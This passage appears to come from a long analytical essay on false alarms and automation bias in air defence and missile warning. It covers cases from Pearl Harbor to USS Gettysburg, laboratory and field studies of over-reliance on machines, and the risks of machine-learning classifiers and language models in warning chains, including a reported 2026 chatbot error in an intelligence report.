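The American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Seven minutes later, the ship's missiles hit the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The main source, the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), draws on tapes from Aegis, the ship's combat system, which recorded the airliner's height, speed and transponder code second by second.

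On the tapes, the airliner climbed steadily to 13,500 feet, where the missiles hit it. It stayed inside a commercial air corridor 20 miles wide and sent the same ordinary transponder code throughout. But the crew told the captain, Will Rogers, that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship and gaining speed.

The F-14 label came from identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. An operator selected the airliner on his console as it left Bandar Abbas and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. His IFF equipment kept querying the area around the airfield as the airliner's symbol moved towards the ship, because he had to move the query area by hand. Investigators thought a military aircraft on the ground could have answered with code 1100, which the crew associated with F-14s. Atmospheric conditions that day let signals travel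 unusually far. The combat system never recorded that code for the airliner, and a second operator who repeated the query got only the ordinary code.

The reported descent is harder to explain. Rogers received correct altitudes until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away. The second operator then began calling out a falling altitude whenever he could break into the ship's internal circuit, and by the end he was shouting. His own readout would have shown the airliner climbing. The senior air-warfare officer passed the reports to Rogers without checking the readout directly in front of him.

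Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are already sure of an attack unconsciously distort the data to fit it. The investigators also thought the operator might have confused altitude with range, which really was falling. Some of the crew's memories may come from after the missiles hit, since several men remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner passed as it fell, 33 seconds after the impact.

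A mix-up between track numbers may also have contributed. The airliner was first track 4474 and then track 4131. A minute or two before the crew fired the missiles, an operator briefly called up 4474, which by then belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the airliner's speed as 445 and 450 knots, although the tapes show about 380. The mix-up is only an inference from these figures, and the investigators ruled out one kind, in which two aircraft share a number.

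The people made the error even though the machine was right, so this wasn't automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence at hand. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the combat system alone. However, the system's design made the altitude harder to check, because the large screens in front of the captain could not show it in real time.

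Rogers had about 3 minutes 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and for much of that time he was directing a gun battle with one of his guns jammed. He had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away but held off, partly because the ship detected no radar signals from it. He also asked for approval from the regional task force commander, who gave it but had no time to verify the ship's report, so his approval added no evidence.

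One officer saw the altitude rising and told Rogers the aircraft was possibly commercial. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. The frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. Its captain judged that the aircraft was not a threat because of its course relative to his ship, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the lack of radar signals and past experience. Two of his crew thought it was carrying pilgrims. The investigation's published timeline does not show anyone on Sides passing these views to Vincennes.

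Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was probably not decisive, because the aircraft had left an airfield that the military also used, was closing on the ship during a battle and had not answered warnings. The failure to answer was weak evidence, however, because the investigators found that such warnings did not make clear which aircraft the ship was calling, and that the pilot was probably not listening to the emergency frequency.

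The investigation took place within the command responsible for the operation, so its favourable judgement of Rogers warrants some caution. The tapes are much stronger evidence because they contradict the ship's own report.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq, March and April 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot crews trusted their system when it was wrong. Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles and can fire with little human involvement.

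Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's transmissions. The computer's criteria were broad, covering many such missiles from around the world and not just those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent.

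The Tornado did not answer the battery's IFF query, probably because its transponder had lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. As with a silent message link, the battery's crew could not tell whether the silence meant a breakdown or an attack. A simpler type of IFF code might have identified the aircraft, but the battery had not loaded those codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic.

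The crew had about one minute to decide. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on teaching them to recognise false alarms. The US Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that American investigators found no negligence. The two inquiries' findings are compatible, because the crew could have correctly followed unsafe rules.

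On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the most detailed explanation. Hawley is an Army psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. After the Tornado's loss, units had put their launchers on standby so that people could take a second look before firing. Radar interference then created a false track of a ballistic missile. A battalion officer ordered the batteries to "bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so making a launcher ready caused it to fire.

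According to Hawley, the interceptor found no ballistic missile, but its seeker found the F/A-18. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, said the aircraft itself had been classified as a ballistic missile. If Hawley is right, the crew may not have known the aircraft was there. An Army board later recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement. Hawley considered that recommendation hindsight bias.

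The base rate was also very different from what Patriot's designers had assumed. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and only nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. If the system misclassified one friendly sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would produce about four false missile reports for every nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile reports would be wrong.

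The board recommended more operator control. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* says the soldiers were in no position to question the sensors when the assumptions behind automatic operation no longer applied. Training had made this worse. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing as saying that officers had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic "have atrophied".

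Hawley had warned about these risks in an unpublished 1992 paper. He doubts that putting a person in charge of an automated system is enough to solve the problem, because people are poor at watching for rare failures and need time to understand what is happening. He thinks an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

After the second loss, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for seeking permission to be practical. The restriction reduced the risk of shooting down friendly aircraft but increased the risk of letting a real missile through. No more ballistic missiles came during the campaign, so the rule was never tested.

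*Machine Failing* (2024) places more of the blame for military accidents on how armed forces buy and develop software. If operators can give feedback only during final testing, it may be too late to fix a confusing display or a basic design fault. One of its examples is the Patriot air defense system's failure to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile. In the best-known case of this kind, in February 1991, a timing error that had built up over about 100 hours of continuous operation made the system look for the Scud in the wrong part of the sky. The display gave no sign of the error, so greater vigilance would not have helped the crew. The missile killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, the day before corrected software arrived.

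### The misaligned radar and flight 752, 8 January 2020

An Iranian air-defence unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 shortly after take-off, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and was expecting retaliation.

Iranian investigators traced the error to a misaligned radar. According to Binnie (2020), the unit was a mobile Tor-M1 missile system whose alignment was off by 107 degrees. With that error, an aircraft 10 kilometres away would appear about 16 kilometres from its true position. Its direction of travel would be off by the same angle, so the airliner, which was climbing away to the north-west, would have appeared to be flying north-east. Iran's civil aviation authority said the misalignment "initiated a hazard chain", DW reported.

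In Iran's account, the operator detected a target that seemed to be approaching Tehran and tried to report it to his command centre, but the message did not get through. He then identified the target as a threat and fired, although procedures required him to receive permission first. A Revolutionary Guard commander, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, said the operator had only ten seconds to decide and had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile.

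An alignment error moves every object on the screen by the same angle, so a crew should be able to detect it before an emergency. If the crew had compared a few earlier airline departures with their known routes, they would have seen all of them in the wrong place. Ten seconds was far too short for that comparison. The failed link also cut the operator off from the only person who might have told him that an airliner had just taken off. But under Iran's own rules he should not have fired while the link was down, so the communication failure does not fully explain what he did.

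Iran International's *Ukrainian Flight Shot Down As Misidentified Target, Iran Final Report Claims* describes a 285-page final report in which Iran again blamed misidentification. Canada, which lost 85 citizens and permanent residents, did not accept this as a full explanation. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* also examined why Iran had left its airspace open. Canada's investigators found no evidence that the attack was premeditated and thought the operator had probably acted alone, but they objected that Iran had focused on low-level mistakes and had not properly explained the misalignment, the poor command arrangements or the decision to let airliners fly.

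Iran controlled the physical evidence and had a strong motive to blame a small crew. Canada had limited access to that evidence and relied partly on intelligence. Canada's objection is persuasive even if every technical detail in Iran's account is true, because closing the airspace would have protected the airliner from all of these errors.

### USS Gettysburg, 22 December 2024

The crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two American F/A-18s for anti-ship cruise missiles launched by the Houthis in Yemen, according to a Business Insider article that Ubiratã Online reprinted. The ship shot down one jet over the Red Sea and narrowly missed the other. Both aviators in the downed jet ejected and survived. The ship's crew also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire.

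The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that Gettysburg's carrier strike group had entered the Red Sea seven days before the shootdown and had launched its first attack on Yemen hours before it. The Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. The crew had good reason to expect missiles that night, but friendly jets were also returning to the carrier.

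The Navy has a code word, "bittersweet", for a possible attack on friendly forces. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) says it was too late to use the word when commanders realised what was happening. The article attributes the accident to rapid mistakes that night and a longer pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The US Navy's summary of the investigation, reprinted by Seawaves, also cited a lack of integrated training.

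The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that Navy officials said the incident was preventable despite the pressure. This judgement is harsher than the one on Vincennes, where the investigators found no negligence. A blog post, flyingpenguin's *Hegseth Bans AI Safety, Three F-15E Shot Down by Friendly Fire*, attributes a later loss of three jets to friendly fire but does not establish what the crews responsible saw or whether they could have caught the error.

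### Experiments on automation bias

Experiments can directly measure how often people follow a machine that is wrong. This rate can't be calculated from accidents, because investigators rarely study cases where someone caught the error.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task. Half had an automated aid that flagged important events, and all had gauges that were always correct. When the aid failed to flag an event, students with the aid missed it 41 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for students without the aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

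Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, gave professional pilots in a simulator a false engine-fire message that the other instruments did not support. All of the pilots shut down the engine. Some later remembered other signs of fire that had not been there, much as the crew of the Vincennes remembered a descent that the tapes do not show.

Experience can reduce automation bias but does not remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans using suggestions the radiologists believed came from an AI system. They had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

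| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| High | 82% | 45% |

The most experienced group resisted wrong suggestions much better than the others, but still gave more wrong answers than right ones on scans with wrong suggestions. All three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so a test that used only correct suggestions would not have shown the difference.

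In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), the experiment closest to air defence, Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants made an initial choice, learned what a human or an AI adviser recommended, and could then change their answer. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. Task difficulty and people's confidence in their own ability also affected how much they relied on the advice.

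This suggests that a short introduction to an AI system could make a crew trust it more without teaching them when it fails. But the participants were members of the public with no lives at stake, so their error rates may not apply to a trained crew.

In three studies in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find that people followed an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert (*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, 2023). This does not contradict the flying experiments, which compared people with and without an aid. People may defer to any adviser who seems competent, as the senior air-warfare officer on Vincennes deferred to his operators.

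Equipment design and an organisation's rules also affect how much people trust the equipment. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. It compares the Army's policies for Patriot with the Navy's for Aegis. Vincennes and Gettysburg both carried Aegis, so the Navy's approach has not prevented misidentification either.

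### The true warning at Opana, 7 December 1941

At 7:02 a.m. on 7 December 1941, two American soldiers at the Opana radar station in Hawaii detected a large group of aircraft about 130 miles to the north. It was the first wave of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. The operators, Joseph Lockard and George Elliott, telephoned the Army's information centre, where most of the staff had just gone off duty.

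Lieutenant Kermit Tyler took the report. He knew that American B-17 bombers were due from California that morning because a local radio station had played music all night, as it did to help arriving crews navigate. He concluded that the radar had detected the bombers and told the operators not to worry about it. The attack began about 35 minutes later.

Tyler used context to judge a warning, as Air Marshal Slemon is said to have done in 1960 when he asked where Khrushchev was. Tyler's explanation was reasonable, since the B-17s were real and were approaching from a similar direction. But he did not test it by asking how many aircraft the operators saw, and they did not tell him. They thought they were looking at more than 50, but only 12 B-17s were coming.

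The destroyer USS Ward had given another warning shortly before 7 a.m., when it reported attacking a submarine near the harbour entrance. That report went through the Navy while the radar report stayed with the Army, and nobody connected the two. Together they would have been much harder to dismiss than either one alone.

Tyler doesn't deserve all the blame. He had worked at the centre only once before, had little training and had no one to supervise him. The centre also had no reliable way to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. It isn't clear how much a correct decision would have changed, but half an hour's warning would have given gun crews and some fighter pilots time to prepare.

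In May 1987, the frigate USS Stark tracked an Iraqi jet in the Persian Gulf but did not treat it as an attacker. The jet fired two missiles that killed 37 sailors. According to Crowe, the United States then revised its rules to make clear that commanders did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. That was an understandable response to a missed attack, but it lowered the threshold for firing on an aircraft that was not attacking. Vincennes shot down the airliner 14 months after the attack on Stark, and the investigators listed the memory of Stark among the influences on Rogers.

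### Do false alarms make people ignore true ones?

Repeated false alarms might also lead receivers to dismiss a warning of a real attack, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Defense Secretary Brown worried about this in 1980. The evidence for the effect is mixed.

In laboratory tasks, people often respond to an alarm according to how reliable it has been. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, found that most participants responded to about the same share of alarms as they expected to be true. This is a poor strategy for rare disasters. In the earlier calm-time example, only about 1 in 550 serious alarms was real, so someone using it would ignore nearly all of them, almost certainly including the real one.

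About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12 to 29 percent more people and injured 14 to 32 percent more. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action.

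Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), by contrast, found in *Cry Wolf Effect?* that a county's actual share of false alarms did not predict whether people took protective action. The paper used four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates were unrelated to their county's record.

The studies' results may differ partly because researchers measured different things. Deaths and injuries are actual outcomes, but they also depend on housing, the time of day and the strength of the tornado, which researchers can only partly allow for. Surveys measure behaviour more directly but rely on people's memories or intentions. People also define false alarms differently. A forecaster may count a warning as correct if a tornado touches down anywhere in the warned area, while a resident ten miles away who saw nothing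 may remember it as a false alarm.

Professional receivers may be less affected if they have other evidence. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Wickens, Rice and colleagues studied alerts that warn controllers of aircraft flying too close together. Nearly half were false, but they found no clear sign that controllers had started to ignore real ones. Controllers can see the traffic for themselves, so they don't have to judge an alert only by how often earlier ones were right.

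When a second false alarm came in June 1980, three days after the first, SAC officers again sent crews to start their engines. One repeat does not show how they would have responded to a tenth. The cry-wolf effect seems real but variable, and it is probably weaker when a receiver can quickly check each alarm.

### Conditions that separate these cases from the alarms that people caught

The cases differ in how much time the receiver had, what other evidence was available, whether the receiver expected an attack, and what the receiver was free to do.

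| Case | Time to decide | Evidence against the mistaken conclusion | Expectation of attack | Receiver's options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, June 1980 | Minutes | Direct sensor feeds, in view | Low that day | Start engines, but not launch missiles |
| Petrov, 1983 | Minutes | Operators and radars reporting no missiles | Raised by recent tension | Confirm the attack or report a malfunction |
| Vincennes, 1988 | 3 minutes 40 seconds | Altitude readout, which the senior officer did not check | High | Fire or hold fire |
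| Tornado, 2003 | About 1 minute | Almost none at the battery | High | Fire or hold fire |
| Flight 752, 2020 | About 10 seconds, by Hajizadeh's account | None within reach | High | Hold fire without permission |
| Opana, 1941 | About 35 minutes | Number of aircraft, which Tyler did not ask for | Low | Pass on the warning or dismiss it |

Extra time helps only if the receiver uses it to look for evidence. Tyler had far longer than the Patriot crew, but he stopped looking once he had a plausible explanation. Still, it mattered that the Patriot crew had only a minute, because a slightly longer track would probably have corrected the classification.

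Independent data also have to reach the person who decides. SAC's duty officers in June 1980 could see that the sensors disagreed with the warning. Rogers relied on people who were repeating one another, although the correct altitude was readily visible. Requiring someone to read out the original sensor value before the ship fired would have addressed this more directly than requiring another approval from a distant commander.

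A receiver's expectations mostly affect which error they are likely to make. Crews who expected an attack mistook friendly or civilian aircraft for enemies, while Tyler, who expected bombers from California, mistook enemy aircraft for them. Petrov is a partial exception. He doubted the warning even though it came at a tense time, partly because it showed so few missiles.

Authority to refuse does little good if training discourages people from using it. The Patriot crew could have held fire, but the Army had taught them to trust the system and shoot early. The operator who shot down flight 752 broke a rule that required him to hold fire. Such a rule works better if the equipment enforces it, for example by requiring a separate release from the command centre, but then a broken communications link could also prevent a crew from stopping a real attack.

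Missile warning officers also had the advantage of being able to begin with a reversible step and leave the launch decision to others. An air-defence crew can send warnings, wait or point its radar at a target, but the next step is to fire. This difference may explain more than any difference in skill, because when a receiver in the missile warning chain made a mistake, someone else usually had time to correct it.

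## Machine learning and language models in warning chains

In older warning systems, programmers wrote the rules that computers used to classify a signal. With machine learning, engineers give a program many labelled examples, such as radar tracks of missiles and satellites, and the program adjusts its settings until its answers mostly match the labels, which makes it a learned classifier. A language model learns from large amounts of text and can summarise reports or answer questions about them. Both kinds of program can change what receivers see before they judge a warning.

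### AI in use, in development and in theory

The best public evidence of current use comes from military intelligence, not missile warning. Lyngaas's CNN article *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* reports that US forces used AI more in the 2026 war with Iran than in any earlier conflict. Its sources said that tools such as Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, had sifted satellite data and intercepted signals to flag potential targets. CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* cites two sources who confirmed the use of Claude, but adds that the Pentagon had not explained exactly how it was using the model. Ordinary staff use AI too, and TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* reports that more than 1.3 million personnel had tried GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for such tools.

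Much less is public about missile warning. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Agahi (2026) describes the existing American systems as semi-automated, with computers detecting and tracking possible launches and people interpreting the results. When Vox asked US Strategic Command about AI in nuclear command and control, the command referred the question to the Defense Department, which did not answer. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a machine-learning classifier already contributes to American missile warnings.

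Agahi mentions two projects. In 2024, the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that adapts commercial technology, announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data to identify threats. Neither announcement shows that warning crews are using the software.

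Automated launch is more speculative. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could, under certain conditions, pass launch authority to a lower-ranking operator if an attack destroyed the leadership. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) consider whether a government might use automation to make its nuclear threats more believable. They gave more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 citizens a scenario in which Russia attacked Estonia and threatened NATO with a nuclear strike if it intervened. In one version, a computer would carry out the threat when it detected NATO intervening.

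According to Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing*, citizens who read the version with an automated threat were over 13 percent more likely to believe Russia would use nuclear weapons. Members of parliament were about 9 percent more likely to support abandoning Estonia's defence. Most participants did not change their position, but the result suggests a government could gain by automating a threat or pretending to. In a real system of this kind, a false detection of NATO forces could lead to a launch with no human to question it.

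### What a learned classifier changes

Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that some risks of using AI in nuclear systems are inherent in machine learning. In missile warning, a basic risk comes from the shortage of examples. Missile tests, space launches and regional wars provide plenty of data on rocket motors, but nobody has recorded a large nuclear missile attack. Engineers have to simulate one, and the simulation contains only what they thought to include.

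The shortage of real attacks also makes testing difficult. To show with 95 percent confidence that a classifier detects at least 99 percent of attacks, engineers would have to test it on about 300 real attacks without a miss. They can simulate as many attacks as they like, but detecting those shows only that the classifier can recognise simulations.

A classifier's confidence score can also mislead someone who reads it as the probability of an attack. Engineers often train a classifier on similar numbers of rare and common events, because otherwise it could be highly accurate without ever reporting the rare ones. Suppose half the training examples are attacks and the classifier gives a new track a score of 99 percent. Even if that score is accurate for the training mix, it represents a likelihood ratio of only 99. If 1 in 100,000 live tracks is an attack, the probability that this one is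 an attack is about 0.1 percent. Engineers can correct the score for the base rate, but they have to assume that rate because nobody can measure it.

A classifier's confidence score may be wrong even for the mix of cases it was trained on. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, it is correct on about 90 percent of the cases it scores at 90 percent. Engineers can check calibration on cases with known answers, but the result applies only to similar cases. A new type of missile, heavy jamming or wreckage from a war in space could make the scores unreliable.

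Unfamiliar objects are a particular problem because a standard classifier must put everything into one of the categories it has learned. It can label an object a missile with high confidence even if nothing of that kind was in its training data. This weakness is older than machine learning, as the people who specified the 1960 system made a similar omission when they forgot the moon. Engineers can add an "unknown" category, but then they have to choose how strange an object must look to be put there. If they set that threshold too low, the classifier could label a real missile of an unfamiliar type "unknown".

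An operator also can't inspect the reasons for a learned classifier's answer the way an engineer can read a written rule. The classifier calculates its answer using thousands or millions of numerical settings, few of which mean anything on their own. According to Fakti.bg, Schwartz and Horowitz warn that the decisions of complex models are hard to explain or verify. Older software was only partly different, since no duty officer in 1980 could have read NORAD's 10 million instructions either. In the minutes available, an officer would probably learn more from seeing the original track or heat reading beside the classifier's answer than from another program's explanation of that answer.

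Agahi points out that AI may detect launches well but lack the political and military context needed to judge whether a launch is a threat. Better training data would not remove this limit. Even a perfect classifier would have identified the Norwegian rocket of 1995 as a rocket, which would not have settled whether it was a threat.

### What machine learning could improve

Learned classifiers are most promising for false signals that engineers have already recorded many times. The Northrop software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. In the earlier calm-time example, a filter that removed 90 percent of the false alarms and 1 percent of the true ones would raise the chance that a single alarm is true from 0.18 percent to about 1.8 percent. It would also reduce serious false alarms from two a year to one every five years.

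However, the alarms that got past such a filter would be the unusual ones, and crews would have less practice handling them. Among past false alarms, a filter might have recognised the object off Oregon in October 1979 as a falling rocket body, if that is what it was. It could have rejected sunlight on clouds in 1983 if engineers had already collected enough recordings of reflections. It would have done little in November 1979, because the simulated missiles were supposed to look real, or in June 1980, because the error occurred after the analysis.

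Agahi suggests that AI could also identify faulty sensors by looking for unusual patterns in their readings. This could help a receiver decide whether a blank screen means there are no missiles or the sensor has failed. But engineers don't need machine learning for every fault. The message-checking programs that NORAD installed after June 1980 are much easier to test than a learned classifier.

Combining data from many sensors, known as fusion, could save time. In 1980, officers compared satellite and radar data by looking at separate displays and telephoning each other. A program could compare the data continuously, and might also find a weak pattern that no single sensor would report.

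A fusion program can introduce a common-cause failure, since all the sensor data pass through it. It also hides disagreements between sensors if the receiver sees only the combined result. In June 1980, such disagreements were among the main reasons officers doubted the alarm. A fused display is therefore safer alongside the direct feeds than in place of them.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

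In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an official intelligence report containing a language model's mistake circulated across the US military, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN made the case public on 18 September.

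According to Lillis and Cohen, the original information came from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii and concerned the ship's cargo manifest. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

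US forces made plans to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the report and discovered the chatbot's role and its mistake. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war".

According to this account, the chatbot introduced the error when it interpreted the manifest data, much as a computer might misidentify a real object that a sensor had correctly detected. CNN could not find out what the cargo really was or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, so the reason for the model's mistake is unknown.

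When the analyst put the claim into the standard format, it was no longer marked as machine output. Officials learned of the chatbot's role only when they investigated, which suggests that the report did not disclose it clearly. The mix of public and secret sources may have made the problem worse, because a reader could not easily tell which source supported the conclusion. Thorne, a computing lecturer, argues in *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust* that an error repackaged as an official report "gains an authority it never earned". Test data can also lose their label when a command centre reformats them.

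CNN credited unnamed officials with finding the error but did not explain why they checked the report. TechRadar notes that nobody has disclosed what verification the report went through beforehand, or whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had introduced a mistake. If a routine check exposed the error, the system worked, though very late, but if the discovery depended on one official's curiosity, the next such report might get through.

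The claim that the report almost started a war is one person's judgement. Boarding a Chinese ship could have led to fighting, but China might only have protested. The whole account depends on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. Later articles, such as The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), relay CNN's reporting, so they do not independently confirm it.

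A ship moves slowly, so officials had time to go back to the underlying information. A missile warning officer given a similarly polished assessment would have minutes at most. The aircraft could also turn round before an armed boarding, which could not be undone.

CNN's sources described conditions that make a repeat likely. One said that other hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, had also appeared in intelligence work. Different parts of the government use different tools, and there is no single standard for verifying the output. Several sources said that young analysts were more likely to trust the tools uncritically, and some older officials complained of pressure to produce intelligence faster.

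The evidence for an AI error is much weaker for the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which critics have also blamed on AI. The strike, on 28 February 2026, killed more than 150 people, most of them children. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and people familiar with the campaign who held humans responsible. Investigators found that the military had missed an intelligence analyst's note and that its systems did not share data, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The case shows that software can quickly carry old mistakes into new decisions, even if it does not create them.

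### Is human control of the launch decision enough?

Chris McGuire, a former State Department expert on nuclear arms control, wants AI in warning systems but not in the decision to use nuclear weapons. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, he calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications) "profoundly wrong" and expects AI to be "hugely beneficial to our early warning systems and detection capabilities". Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House, adds in the same discussion that faster detection might give a president more time and information before deciding.

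Judging by Barrett and colleagues' model of false alarms, two extra minutes would reduce the share of false submarine alarms that officers fail to resolve in time from about 40 percent to about 24 percent. But if checking a convincing machine assessment doubled the average time officers took, the share would rise to about 65 percent. McGuire's case therefore depends on AI making false alarms easier to resolve as well as detecting real launches faster.

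Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, worry more about what happens before the launch decision. They argue that current AI systems could amplify people's cognitive blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. A president with full authority over the weapons could still make a terrible decision because the information was wrong.

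Lin (2025) had raised this problem in a presentation to Pugwash, an organisation of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons. He asked what a human "in the loop" would mean if the president were "being informed only by screens driven by GPT", a family of language models. He also asked whether the phrase was meant to cover the assessment of early-warning information or only the final decision. Erin Dumbacher argues in Foreign Affairs that people should keep control of early-warning systems until engineers can prevent problems such as hallucination.

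Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, doubts that human control will solve the problem at either stage, and uses the Chinese ship as his main example. He also cites a +972 Magazine report that Israeli personnel in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system for identifying Hamas targets, although it was wrong in as many as 10 percent of cases. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told him that bad analysts had always failed to question their data. She thinks AI makes it easier for them to feel confident and harder to see where the data came from.

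Recent research supports part of this argument. Defense One (2026) reports that Wharton researchers found people relied on a language model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper found that a popular chatbot's tendency to agree with users gave them false confidence. These findings fit the older experiments on automation bias, but they concern chatbot users with no one checking their work, so they may not apply to a trained warning crew with several displays.

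Keating is right that putting a person at the end of the chain is not much of a safeguard by itself, but people can still catch errors. In the ship incident, one person spread the chatbot's error, and others stopped it when they went back to the evidence. Their authority to cancel the operation would have been of little use if they had seen only the finished report.

### Which commitments reach warning systems

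Most commitments on human control of nuclear weapons concern the decision to use them. The closest to an exception is in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, where the US government promises to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing decisions by ..." about starting or ending nuclear use. Britain and France adopted versions of this promise later that year, according to Vaddi.

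| Commitment | Status | Does it reach warning systems? |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Government policy | Arguably, because a warning informs the president's decision |
| Biden–Xi statements, November 2024 | Matching political statements | No, they cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| US defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 | Statement of policy in law | Not expressly |

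The word "informing" could cover a missile warning, but the sentence does not specify what the human must do. An officer would be in the loop whether they read out a classifier's answer or compared it with the direct feeds. The promise is also executive policy, which a later administration can change without Congress.

President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping made a narrower commitment in November 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Vaddi said he would not call it an agreement, but he valued having the same sentence in both countries' accounts of the meeting. Either country could let AI produce its missile warnings without contradicting the statement.

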